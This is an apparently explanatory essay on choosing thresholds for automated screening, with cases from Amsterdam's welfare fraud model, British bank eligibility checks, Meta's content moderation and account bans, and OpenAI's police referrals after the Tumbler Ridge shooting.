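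That score was not a calibrated probability. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients. Suppose the model was calibrated for a group in which half the cases were worth investigating. In a group where only 7% were, a score of 0.56 would correspond to a probability of about 9%, using the odds correction from the ovarian tumour example. The true rate is unknown because caseworkers miss some errors, but Lighthouse Reports also concluded that the threshold was too low.

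An enforcement employee decided whether a flagged application deserved investigation. If it did, a second employee investigated and a third made the final decision, according to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register. The score therefore could not lead to anyone losing a benefit until three people had looked at the case. European data protection law restricts decisions made by software alone, and the entry describes Smart Check as only advisory.

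### Bias and the attempt to correct it

The developers tested the first version on applications from 2021 and 2022. Staff reinvestigated the flagged cases, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western nationality. Lighthouse Reports also compared Dutch and non-Dutch applicants on four measures.

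| First version of the model | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group that the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of the group that it flagged wrongly | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrong flags among people not worth investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags among all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse by the first three measures but better by the last, because a flag on a non-Dutch applicant was more likely to be right. No ordinary model can equalise all of these measures when two groups' applications contain errors at different rates. The city chose to equalise the share of each group that the model flagged wrongly, to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

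Amsterdam tried to reduce bias in its welfare fraud model by changing how much each past case counted in training. Cases in which investigators had found a problem counted for less if the applicant had a non-Western nationality and for more if the nationality was Western, and the reverse applied to cases without a problem. In tests, this removed most of the bias in wrong flags between the two groups but widened the gap in how often flags were right. If the old labels were accurate, the city was now requiring stronger evidence to flag non-Western applicants, but if caseworkers had been too quick to find fault with migrants, it was only correcting their mistakes. The city had admitted that the labels were subjective, so the data could not be used to tell which was true.

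The city ran a live pilot on nearly 1,600 applications in 2023. The model sent more people to investigators instead of fewer, and its flags were about as likely to be right as caseworkers' flags. The bias also reversed. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely than non-Dutch applicants.

Some of that reversal may be due to chance. If half the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men (an invented figure), a 22% gap would be about 26 people. The comparison with caseworkers is uncertain too. The Pulitzer Center reports that a caseworker reviewed the same applications as the model, but Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced the old screening, which would have left nothing to compare it with at the time. The rise in investigations is harder to dismiss, and it defeated the project's main purpose.

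In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later said that he could not have justified a system that showed such bias. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, had wanted about another year to refine the model, but conceded that the city could not rule out that it discriminated. The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for a review by the consulting firm Deloitte.

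Amsterdam went back to relying on caseworkers, whose choices its own tests had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, considers this an evasion. Caseworkers' bias is a good reason to measure and correct their choices, but it does not justify a model that sends more people to investigators without finding errors more reliably.

### Is an investigation itself a harm?

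Both the city and its critics considered needless investigations a burden. Investigators can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes unannounced, and families may wait for money in the meantime. More than half of investigations into applications find no wrongdoing. Harry Bodaar, a policy adviser to the city and former fraud investigator, said that in such cases the city may have "wrongly harassed people".

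They disagreed about whether better selection could justify the burden. The city compared Smart Check with other ways of choosing whom to investigate. Until 2007 it had visited every applicant at home, and it argued that any selection was an improvement on that and that a good model would select better than caseworkers. It also argued that investigations can help applicants, because finding an error early keeps it from growing into a debt. In its documents, the city projected that Smart Check would keep up to 125 people out of debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

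The Participation Council, a 15-member advisory body that includes benefit recipients, persuaded the city to drop age and several other variables. In March 2022 it still asked the city to abandon the project, arguing that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so scoring everyone was disproportionate. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, objected to judging people by the past behaviour of others, however well the developers balanced the results.

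A low base rate does not by itself rule out investigating. Radiologists recommend a biopsy when the chance of cancer is just above 2%. But a woman agrees to a biopsy and benefits if it finds a tumour, whereas an applicant cannot easily refuse an investigation, and much of the benefit goes to the taxpayer. That difference supports a higher threshold for investigating than the savings alone would suggest. By the formula, the city should investigate when the probability is 25% or higher if a needless investigation is a third as bad as a missed error.

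The threshold should also depend on what the investigator does. Providing a missing document takes an honest applicant a few minutes, while an unannounced visit may frighten her. Smart Check used one cut-off to refer people to a department that could do both. Separate thresholds would answer part of the council's objection, but not de Zwart's, which applies to the scoring itself. Procedural rights may not satisfy the people affected either. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes research in which benefit recipients rejected AI in welfare decisions, and a hypothetical right of appeal raised their trust only slightly.

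### Bank checks in Britain

Under Britain's Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Act 2025, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) can send a bank an eligibility verification notice. The bank must then search accounts that receive certain benefits for signs that the holder may not qualify, and report the matches. The main example is savings above £16,000, which generally disqualify people from Universal Credit, the main benefit for working-age people on low incomes. Another is a long stay abroad. The bank may identify the account and its holder, but may not hand over a list of transactions.

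A balance above the limit does not prove that the person is breaking the rules. The money may belong to a relative or come from a compensation payment that the rules disregard. The match is therefore a lead. Ministers have said that it will not by itself count as evidence of fraud, and that an official will make any decision about a person's benefits. Michigan failed to make this distinction between a mismatch in the records and an intention to deceive.

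The Act also gives the DWP severe powers to recover debts. The Child Poverty Action Group, a charity, explains that the DWP can take money directly from bank accounts, and that a person who has not repaid an overpayment of at least £1,000 may lose their driving licence. These powers apply to established debts, so a bank's match should not lead to them directly, but this protects people only if someone properly investigates the match before a debt is established. In Michigan, debts also became final after formal steps, often without anyone having examined the case.

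Privacy campaigners such as Big Brother Watch object that the checks cover everyone on the listed benefits, including people nobody suspects. With so many people checked, even a small share of mistaken matches could mean inquiries into many honest people. The government replies that the data are limited, that people make the decisions, and that an independent reviewer will report on the power. It also points to the cost of doing nothing. Benefit overpayments were recently nearly £10 billion a year, according to the Public Sector Fraud Authority (2026). That figure includes honest error as well as fraud, so it supports checking payments more than it supports treating people as suspects because banks flagged them.

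The consultation on the DWP's code of practice for the notices drew 12 relevant responses. Officials did not consider comments that disagreed with the Act itself, according to the DWP's *Government response to the Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Act*. Critics could therefore influence how the department uses the power, but not whether it should screen people without suspicion, which was the main objection.

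The bank-check provisions came into force two months after the Act passed in December 2025, under the *Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 1) Regulations* (2025). The minister Andrew Western told Parliament that the government published the final codes on 14 May 2026 (Western (2026), in *Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Act 2025*). The DWP could then start sending notices. Hogan Lovells' *Banks' and EMIs' new information and account direct deduction obligations* reports that the department has promised "test and learn" periods. The department could use them to record how many matches are overpayments, how many of those overpayments involve fraud and how many honest people it had to question, and then set a threshold from those records before the checks reach millions of accounts.

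## Content moderation at Meta

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and Threads, also screens people who are not under suspicion. Its users post hundreds of billions of items every quarter, and software makes most decisions about which items break the rules. The company can choose among more responses than a benefit agency or a bank can.

| Action level | When Meta uses it | Effect |
|---|---|---|
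| No action | The software predicts no violation | The post circulates normally |
| Label | A post may mislead readers | Readers see added context, such as a note written by other users |
| Reduced distribution | The software predicts a violation that nobody has confirmed | Fewer people see the post |
| Human review | The case is unclear, potentially harmful or spreading fast | A reviewer decides |
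| Removal | Software or a reviewer finds a violation | The post disappears |
| Strike | Meta counts a removal against the user | A warning, then growing restrictions |
| Loss of account | Strikes pass a limit, or one violation is extreme | The user loses contacts, photos and sometimes a business |
| Report to NCMEC | Apparent child sexual exploitation | The police may investigate |

The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) is the US clearinghouse that receives such reports and passes them to the police. Meta can combine responses, for example by removing a post, adding a strike and closing the account at the same time.

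Strikes build up slowly on Facebook. The first normally brings a warning, the seventh a one-day ban on posting and the tenth a 30-day ban, according to Meta's *Restricting accounts*. Strikes expire after a year, and Meta does not add one for every piece of content it removes, according to its *Counting strikes*. Users can erase a first minor strike by taking a short course. Nearly half of those who answered a question about the rule they broke said they had not known it, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025).

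### Confidence, severity and audience

Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes a model that predicts whether a post breaks a rule and a separate program that then decides whether to delete the post, reduce its distribution or send it to a reviewer. How far Meta reduces a post's distribution depends partly on the model's confidence and the poster's past violations, according to Meta's *Types of Content We Demote*. Meta decides which posts its reviewers should see first by considering how much harm a post could do, how fast it is spreading and how likely it is to break the rules.

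Audience size affects the need for a check more than it affects the threshold for removal. A widely seen post does more harm if it breaks the rules, but removing it by mistake also deprives more readers. If both losses grow in proportion to the audience, their ratio stays the same, and so does the single threshold. But a review takes the same amount of staff time for any post. As an invented example, suppose that leaving up a violating post causes a loss of 1 per 1,000 views, that wrongly removing an acceptable one causes a loss of 4 per 1,000 expected views, and that a review counts as a loss of 2 and always gives the right answer.

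| Expected views | Leave up | Send to a reviewer | Remove without review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Below 80% | Never | Above 80% |
| 10,000 | Below 20% | 20% to 95% | Above 95% |
| 100,000 | Below 2% | 2% to 99.5% | Above 99.5% |

The thresholds depend on the severity of the violation. If the rule concerns something far worse, and leaving the post up does 36 units of harm per 1,000 views, even a post with 1,000 expected views should go to a reviewer when the probability of a violation reaches 5.6%, and come down without review when it reaches 50%.

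Meta has also used expected audience to help decide which of its possible mistakes to review first. An Oversight Board case text in CYRILLA, a database of digital rights law, describes a queue of posts that Meta may have removed wrongly. Meta ranks the posts by the probability of a mistake, the predicted number of views, the sensitivity of the topic and the identity of the poster. Reviewers check them only when they have time. This ranking makes sense if the aim is to reduce total harm, but it makes Meta less likely to correct mistakes that affect people with few followers.

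### The January 2025 change

On 7 January 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the company would moderate less. *More Speech, Fewer Mistakes* (Zuckerberg, 2025) presented the change as a return to the company's roots in free expression. Meta would require much higher confidence before its filters removed a post. Automated searches would concentrate on illegal content and severe violations, and Meta would rely more on users to report less severe ones. The company also ended its fact-checking partnerships in the United States.

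Meta also changed its use of demotion, its term for reducing a post's distribution. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of policy, wrote that the company was demoting too many posts based on its software's predictions of violations. Platformer's *Meta just flipped the switch that prevents misinformation from spreading* quotes his announcement that Meta would end most of these demotions and require greater confidence for the rest.

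Zuckerberg acknowledged that the new policy was a trade-off. Truth on the Market (2025), a blog on law and economics, describes it as a choice between erring towards too much speech and too little. Raising a threshold does force that choice, but Meta also made changes that need not involve a trade-off. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company switched off automated systems that made too many mistakes, gave other classifiers more information and sometimes required more than one layer of review before removal. The report gives no figures for the old or new thresholds.

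### Mistakes and harmful content since then

Meta measures enforcement mistakes by precision, or positive predictive value. Reviewers label samples of the posts it acted on, and sometimes two people label the same post and a third settles disagreements, according to Meta's *Precision* (2025). The company measures harmful content by prevalence, the estimated share of all views that go to violating posts. The later figures come from Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) and *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

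| Period | Mistaken removals | Prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 10% to 20% of removals, excluding large spam attacks | 0.06–0.07% |
| Early 2025 | US mistakes down by half | About 0.09% |
| Spring 2025 | US mistakes down by more than 75% | Rose further |
| Summer 2025 | Under 10% of removals on Facebook, under 13% on Instagram | 0.19–0.20% |
| Late 2025 | Steady, except that a bug briefly more than doubled false positives | 0.15–0.16% |
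| Spring 2026 | About 9% on Facebook, 8% on Instagram | 0.20–0.21% |

The prevalence of violent content on Facebook, meaning its share of views, roughly tripled in 18 months. Meta attributed part of the early rise to its work on reducing mistakes. It later pointed to changes in how reviewers labelled samples and, in 2026, to events in the news. Outsiders cannot separate these causes. Meta also planned to start using AI in 2026 to help measure prevalence. Other harmful content changed much less. Bullying on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08% in early 2025. Nudity and sexual activity fell to 0.07–0.08% by the spring of 2026, after Meta used language models to find more of it.

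The 75% fall in mistakes in the United States may partly reflect fewer removals, so it does not show that the remaining removals became that much more reliable. Meta reported acting on fewer posts in many policy areas. If a company cuts its removals from 100 to 40 and its error rate from 15% to 9%, its mistakes fall from 15 to 3.6, a drop of 76%, mostly because it removed less.

The company also emphasised that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all posts in the third quarter of 2025. But 0.1% of 100 billion posts would be 100 million. For someone whose post Meta has just removed, the relevant figure is the share of removals that were mistakes, which was about one in ten.

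Supporters can point to the fall in mistakes. Inserra (2025) praised the change on free-expression grounds in *Embracing Expression at Meta Requires Changes that Transcend Politics*. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2025), a digital rights group, gave more guarded support. It cited a report that Meta's systems had heavily censored LGBTQ+ content, and hoped that Meta would loosen its restrictions evenly, not only on contested American political topics.

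SMEX, a digital rights organisation based in Lebanon, objects that Meta loosened its rules at the same time. Posts that used to be violations no longer count towards prevalence, so the actual rise may be larger than the small one reported. This is a good reason to distrust comparisons between figures from before and after January 2025 wherever the rules changed. The objection matters less for violent content, because the reported figure rose anyway.

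### Losing a mild response

Demoting a post limits the damage while Meta is unsure whether the post violates its rules. It is not a check, because it gives Meta no new information about the post. If demotion caused half the harm of leaving a violating post up and half the loss of removing an acceptable one, it would never be better than both leaving the post up and removing it. Demotion is useful when it prevents most of the harm and restricts legitimate speech only slightly.

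Suppose that leaving up a violating post does 100 units of harm and removing an acceptable one also does 100. Demoting a violating post reduces its harm to 30, and demoting an acceptable post does 20 units of harm. To minimize expected harm, Meta should leave up posts with less than a 22% probability of violating its rules, demote those between 22% and 73%, and remove those above 73%. If demotion were not an option, it should remove posts above 50%.

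| Probability of violation | Leave up | Demote | Remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40 | 24 | 60 |
| 60% | 60 | 26 | 40 |

Ending demotion would therefore raise the expected loss in both cases. If Meta also set its removal threshold above 60%, the second post would circulate at full reach, and the expected loss would be more than twice what it is under demotion.

The argument for ending demotions is that they harm users more than this example assumes. Users may not notice that fewer people are seeing a post, and they cannot appeal a mistake they don't know about. Meta then receives few complaints that might reveal an unreliable classifier. Platformer is concerned about misinformation, because Meta used to limit the reach of posts that fact-checkers had rated false.

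Meta still demotes content that likely violates its rules in areas such as hate speech, bullying, scams and terrorism, and removes it only if the violation is confirmed, according to its *Content Likely Violating our Community Standards*. In July 2025 the company dropped fourteen other demotion guidelines, including those for repeat violators and for posts that spread suspiciously fast, according to its *Content Distribution Guidelines*.

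Instagram has a similar gap in its penalties for accounts. In June 2026, the Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its moderation decisions, examined a permanent ban for the first time. *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026) concerns a user with more than 70,000 followers who had posted two pictures of a journalist with a bullseye over her face. Meta acted on the threats only after the journalist complained to employees she knew. It removed a different post after its first internal review, then found the threats in a second review and closed the account.

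The Board upheld the ban but criticised the choice of penalties. Meta does not temporarily suspend Instagram accounts for breaking its rules. It only stops them from broadcasting live, a feature limited to accounts with more than 1,000 followers. It had imposed that restriction on this user ten times. For a violation it considers extreme, Meta can only close the account permanently or let the strikes accumulate. The Board suggested a long but temporary suspension where there are mitigating factors. Like a delayed bank transfer, such a suspension could also give a reviewer time to establish the facts when the evidence is unclear, while preventing further threats.

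### Known images and new ones

Platforms find child abuse images in two ways, which give evidence of very different strength. Matching software turns an image into a short code, called a hash, and compares it with the hashes of images that people have already identified as abuse. A classifier assesses the content of images that nobody has reviewed before, and may have to guess whether the person pictured is 17 or 21.

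When software matches an image to one a person has already judged, the remaining doubt is mostly about whether the two images are the same. That doubt is larger when the software accepts near-copies. Meta gives the example of a misleading health headline. A screenshot of the headline with a menu bar on top should match the original, but a version in which two changed words make the headline true should not.

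The difference matters most when abuse images are rare. Suppose that 100 million uploads include 1,000 abuse images, 600 of them already on a list. Software that finds all 600 and makes one false match in every 10 million other uploads would produce about ten false alarms, so 98% of its flags would be right. A classifier that catches 90% of all 1,000 images and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the other uploads would produce about 100,000 false alarms, and under 1% of its flags would be right. These error rates are invented, but a classifier has to be extremely accurate to match the reliability of a good list. However, a list cannot find an image of a child whose abuse nobody has discovered.

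Even for a crime this severe, a low probability of guilt does not justify every severe response. The severity raises *M*, the loss from missing abuse, but it also raises *F* if the response amounts to an accusation. Hiding a new image until a reviewer has looked at it does little harm to an innocent person, so a classifier's flag may be enough. Closing an account for child exploitation needs stronger evidence, yet Meta can do so after a single violation, without the protection of the strike system. That system gives users some protection against random mistakes, since ten wrong removals in a row are unlikely, but less against a classifier that misreads the same user's photographs in the same way each time.

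American law requires platforms to report apparent child sexual abuse material that they know about. This low standard is reasonable if the police treat the report as a lead, as with a bank's report of a suspicious payment. In the last quarter of 2025, Meta sent more than 2.6 million reports to NCMEC, over 2 million of them about photos and videos, but its totals do not separate matches from classifier judgements. According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), people make the final decision to inform the police where the law requires it. Chatbot companies also have to decide when to refer users to the police, and OpenAI has its own rules for this.

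### The accounts suspended in 2025

In 2025 tens of thousands of people complained that Meta had closed their accounts by mistake, often for alleged child sexual exploitation. More than 500 contacted the BBC. The BBC's *Angry, confused and worried about police* describes a 21-year-old Texan who lost her Instagram account for just over two weeks. Nobody told her which post had broken the rules. She wondered whether the software had mistaken her and a friend of the same age for children in a photo of them wearing bikini tops. Meta restored the account about seven hours after the BBC raised her case.

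A former teacher from London, whom the BBC calls Ryan, lost his account in May under the same policy and feared that the police would come to his door. The BBC understands that a human moderator reviewed the case in June and concluded that he had broken the policy. At the end of July Instagram restored the account and apologised, saying that he had done nothing wrong, but it banned him again hours after the BBC asked about his experience. Because the moderator had agreed with a decision that Meta later withdrew, a reviewer's agreement should not be assumed to be corroboration.

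Other cases did not involve children. Meta suspended Duncan Edmonstone, who has advanced lung cancer, for 12 days under its cybersecurity rules, which cut him off from his support groups. Yassmine Boussihmed, who runs a dress shop in Eindhoven, lost a business account with more than 5,000 followers in April. Meta restored it the week the BBC asked about it.

Meta told Social Media Today that it had fixed a "technical error" affecting some Facebook Groups, but it denied a wider problem on Facebook or Instagram. It admitted more in South Korea, where a lawmaker quoted in Asia Business Daily's *My Post Is Pornography?* relayed the company's statement that it had "excessively suspended" some accounts and was restoring them.

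A South Korean regulator opened an investigation in 2026. According to Digital Today, one of the regulator's officials presumed the suspensions were a side effect of changes Instagram had made to its algorithm under pressure over child safety. A greater fear of missing abuse would lower the threshold for a ban, but the official's explanation is unconfirmed.

Nobody outside Meta knows how many of the bans were wrong. The restored accounts can't be used to estimate the number, because journalists heard mostly from people who thought they were innocent. But the number can be large even if most decisions are right. In July 2025 Meta said that it had removed 635,000 accounts over sexualised comments and imagery involving children. If 99% of those decisions were correct, about 6,350 accounts would still have been wrongly removed. Meta's rate of mistaken removals fell in the same months, but that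 rate covers posts of every kind and could improve while bans for child exploitation became less accurate.

### Reasons and appeals in the European Union

The EU's Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online platforms, requires a platform to give users a statement of reasons when it restricts their posts or accounts for illegal content or a breach of its rules. This applies to demotion as well as removal and suspension. The statement must give the facts behind the decision, the law or rule that the user broke and how to challenge the decision. Where relevant, it must also disclose whether software detected the post or made the decision. Boussihmed had a right to such a statement, but the BBC found that Meta had not told any of the people interviewed which post it had objected to.

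Users have at least six months to complain to the platform for free, and so do people who reported a post that it left up. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on these complaints, and the platform may not rely on automation alone. This rule is narrower than Europe's general limits on automated decisions because it applies only after somebody complains. Meta has adopted a similar principle for its most serious penalty, closing an account. When it announced a gradual move to AI-led enforcement in March 2026, it kept people in charge of the final decision on appeals against closures. The AI systems may well make fewer mistakes than the old ones. In early tests on sexual solicitation, AI found more than twice as many violations as human reviewers and made over 60% fewer mistakes.

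Platforms must also publish how many complaints they received, how many decisions they reversed and how accurate their automated tools are. Meta (2025) published such a report on Facebook for the first half of 2025. The reversal count is easy to misread because it depends on who appeals, as in Michigan, and on how carefully the platform reconsiders.

Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts, 90 of them wrongly. If 30% of the users whose posts were wrongly removed appeal, and 2% of the others do, the platform receives about 45 appeals, 27 of them justified. Careful reviewers who reverse 90% of the wrong removals and 5% of the right ones will reverse 56% of the appealed decisions. Reviewers who tend to accept the software's answer, and reverse only 20% of the wrong removals and the same 5% of the right ones, will reverse 14%. In both cases 9% of the original removals were wrong, but judged by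 the reversal rate, the removals look more accurate under the worse reviewers.

A sudden rise in reversals for one rule or language is still a good reason to examine the classifier behind it. A fall is harder to interpret. Meta reported fewer appeals and fewer restored posts in early 2025, but it was also removing less. The restored posts counted in Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* also include some that Meta restored without any appeal or because circumstances had changed, which makes the totals harder to interpret.

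A random sample avoids the bias that comes from who appeals, provided the reviewers do not know the original decision. Meta already samples the posts it acts on. A separate sample of closed accounts, broken down by the rule Meta applied, would show how often it wrongly accuses people of child exploitation.

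## When OpenAI tells the police about a user

Most of Meta's child abuse reports concern pictures that already exist, but a chatbot company sometimes has to judge whether a user who describes an attack in a private conversation means to carry it out. American and Canadian law allow the company to tell the police in an emergency but do not require it to, so each company sets its own threshold. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, published its procedure in April 2026, two months after a user it had banned but decided not to report attacked a school.

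### From flag to referral

In the procedure described in OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), software, including classifiers and reasoning models, first searches conversations and account behaviour for signs of a breach. Trained reviewers then read the flagged messages, the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the case, ban the user or send the case for a deeper investigation, in which staff assess the risk using structured criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases.

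OpenAI has since added milder responses, which Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT teen safety*, describes. The full range is now as follows:

| Response | When OpenAI uses it |
|---|---|
| Dismissal or lower priority | A reviewer sees little risk or no violation |
| Ending the chat | The user seems to be fixating on violence or on seriously harming somebody |
| Pausing the account | ChatGPT has ended several chats for that reason |
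| Ban | The user has broken a rule that OpenAI punishes with a ban |
| Notice to a parent | A teenager with a linked account shows signs of acute distress, or loses the account over violence |
| Referral to the police | The conversations indicate an "imminent and credible risk" of harm to others |

OpenAI attaches no probability to any of these levels and has not published the structured criteria. A reviewer deciding on a ban can tell from the messages whether they broke the rules, but staff deciding on a referral must predict what the user will do. OpenAI can therefore have enough evidence to ban a user while having little idea whether that user is dangerous.

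A banned user can appeal, but the published procedure mentions no appeal against a referral to the police and does not commit OpenAI to telling the user that it has made one.

### The Tumbler Ridge account

In June 2025 a user from Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT over several days. OpenAI's software flagged the messages, and about a dozen employees discussed them, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which summarises reporting by the Wall Street Journal. Some employees saw signs of real violence and urged senior managers to contact the Canadian police, but management decided against it. The company banned the account, and a spokeswoman later said the messages had not shown a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others".

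On 10 February 2026 the user, an 18-year-old, killed her mother and brother at home. She then went to the local secondary school, where she killed five students and an educational assistant before shooting herself (Chiang, 2026, *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting*). At least 25 other people were wounded. OpenAI contacted the police after it learned of the attack. After the police released her name, the company discovered that she had used a second ChatGPT account, which its system for catching banned users had missed.

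O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, set out the company's response in a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February. She wrote that OpenAI had made its criteria for police referrals more flexible, because a user may be about to commit violence without discussing the target, the means and the timing in a chat. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would refer the account it had banned in June 2025. She also promised direct contacts with the Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic reviews of the thresholds in the automated systems.

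O'Leary dated the work with outside experts to "several months ago", so some of these changes came before the shooting. In her letter, she doesn't mention any review of accounts that OpenAI had already banned under the old criteria. When an institution lowers its threshold for acting, the cases it recently rejected are the obvious place to look for ones that now qualify.

The old criteria also combined whether a threat is credible with whether it is imminent. These are better judged separately, because the first is about probability and the second is about time. The attack came about eight months after the ban, so a reviewer who had known in June that the user was dangerous might still have concluded, correctly, that nothing was imminent. A distant threat is a good reason to choose a slower and milder check over an emergency call, but only if somebody keeps watching. The ban instead gave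 OpenAI no new information about the user and ended its monitoring of that account, while she kept using another.

### What hindsight leaves out

The case is strong evidence that the old criteria missed something important, but it is weak evidence for where the new threshold should be. Ministers, journalists and lawyers have examined this account because of what its owner did. Nobody outside OpenAI has examined the other accounts it banned for violent conversations that summer, most of whose owners presumably hurt no one. Reporting every account that looked like hers would have been an easy decision if there were ten, but if there were 10,000, the police would have needed some other way to choose among them.

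The employees who wanted to call the police were right about this user. It is unknown how often their colleagues had urged a report about somebody who then did nothing, and such cases don't reach the newspapers. O'Leary's statement that OpenAI would refer the account today is weak evidence about the new criteria, since everybody at the company knew by then what the user had done. For better evidence, OpenAI could have reviewers apply the new criteria to all the accounts it banned for violence in 2025, without telling them which one was hers, and publish how many they would refer.

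### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose that 500 million people use a chatbot in a quarter, and that 500 of them are planning a serious attack and reveal some of this in their chats. The software flags 90% of these plotters and one in 10,000 of everybody else, which makes 450 correct flags and about 50,000 wrong ones. Fewer than 1% of the flags are right because plotters are so rare. Reviewers then pass on 80% of the flagged plotters and 2% of the flagged harmless users, which leaves 360 plotters and 1,000 others for the deeper investigation.

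The investigators can follow a strict rule or a loose one. Under the strict rule, they refer half the remaining plotters and 2% of the harmless users. Under the loose rule, which does not require a named target, means and time, they refer 80% of the plotters and 20% of the harmless users. The table also gives the results if there are only 50 plotters.

| Plotters among the users | Rule | Plotters referred | Harmless users referred | Share of referrals that are right |
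|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | Strict | 180 | 20 | 90% |
| 500 | Loose | 288 | 200 | 59% |
| 50 | Strict | 18 | 20 | 47% |
| 50 | Loose | 29 | 200 | 13% |

If there are 500 plotters, loosening the rule catches 108 more of them and refers 180 more harmless people to the police. That is worth doing if missing a plotter is at least 1.7 times as bad as a needless referral. If there are 50 plotters, the same change catches about 11 more, and missing one must be at least about 17 times as bad. Either ratio is easy to accept if a missed plotter commits a school shooting and a needless referral leads only to a polite conversation at someone's front door.

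But both losses are harder to estimate than that. The loss from missing a plotter is only the harm that the police would have prevented, and a visit does not always prevent an attack. Many threats also concern something less deadly than a massacre. On the other side, OpenAI has expressed concern about police visits to people who may have broken no law. Van Dort's *Closing the Reporting Gap*, a commentary in a Minnesota law journal, adds that such a visit can startle people and escalate. Part of the loss also falls on users who are never referred. 虎嗅网's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026), a Chinese article on an early referral, warns that people who fear surveillance may censor themselves, which would hide those most in need of help. It compares the problem with the *Tarasoff* case in California, which concerned therapists whose patients threaten other people.

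### More than 200 referrals

OpenAI announced on 30 October 2026 that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter. Under the invented figures, about 200 referrals could come from a strict rule, with 90% of referrals correct, or from a loose one, with 13% correct. The total alone therefore cannot show whether OpenAI's threshold is too high or too low.

OpenAI published few other details about its law enforcement referrals. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company did not disclose the countries and agencies involved, how many threats named a particular person, how many referrals led to arrests or charges, or the total for any earlier quarter. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) adds that OpenAI gave no count of banned accounts and did not define the warning signs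 it looks for. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives totals for January to June 2026, including 126,597 child safety reports to NCMEC and 28 emergency government requests for data, but does not include violence referrals.

OpenAI wrote that its referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots, and linked to two news stories. One concerns a 36-year-old farmer in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo. The authorities accused him of using ChatGPT for two months to discuss killing his eight-year-old son and attacking the police. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. He left custody on 13 August after 54 days, with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. That means his detention began around 20 June, and the referral came in an earlier quarter than the 200.

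His lawyer denies that he is guilty and objects that investigators received only what the man typed, without ChatGPT's replies. A violent sentence can be a plan, a line in a story or a reply to something the chatbot suggested, and the chatbot's replies are often the best evidence of which it was. OpenAI's reviewers read flagged messages in context for this reason, and an investigator who has only the user's messages cannot repeat their check.

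A better-documented case comes from Florida, where in 2026 a 25-year-old financial analyst told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. OpenAI reported him to the FBI, which gave two months of his messages to the local sheriff's office in May, again without ChatGPT's replies, according to IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026). Officers first went to check that the woman was safe. She described his jealous and controlling behaviour and had screenshots of many harassing and threatening messages he had sent her. Detectives compared these with the chats before the arrest. In August he pleaded guilty to three charges, including aggravated stalking, and received eight years' probation.

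The Florida police treated the referral as a lead and then corroborated it with the woman's screenshots, which did not depend on OpenAI having understood the chats correctly. They could find this evidence because the man had already harassed her. Police would find much less evidence about a user who had told only the chatbot. The chats were also not reliable on every point. The man told ChatGPT that he had bought a rifle, a pistol and a shotgun, but his lawyer said that he owned no guns, as 박 (2026) reports in *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포*.

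OpenAI has promised to publish a Community Safety Report every six months. The first, due in early 2027, will cover the second half of 2026. The reports will include anonymised examples and "relevant data", but the company has not committed to particular figures. To judge the threshold, readers would need to know how many accounts reach each step from flag to referral, and what the police found afterwards. OpenAI can count the accounts itself, but it needs the police forces it contacts to tell it what they found.

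### Should the law require a report?

Van Dort concludes that OpenAI broke neither Canadian nor American law by staying silent in 2025. The US Stored Communications Act normally stops a provider from giving the government its customers' messages. A provider may disclose them if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury requires disclosure without delay. The EU's Digital Services Act goes further by requiring online platforms to promptly inform the authorities of content that suggests a serious threat to life or safety. It is less clear how far that duty applies to private chats with a chatbot.

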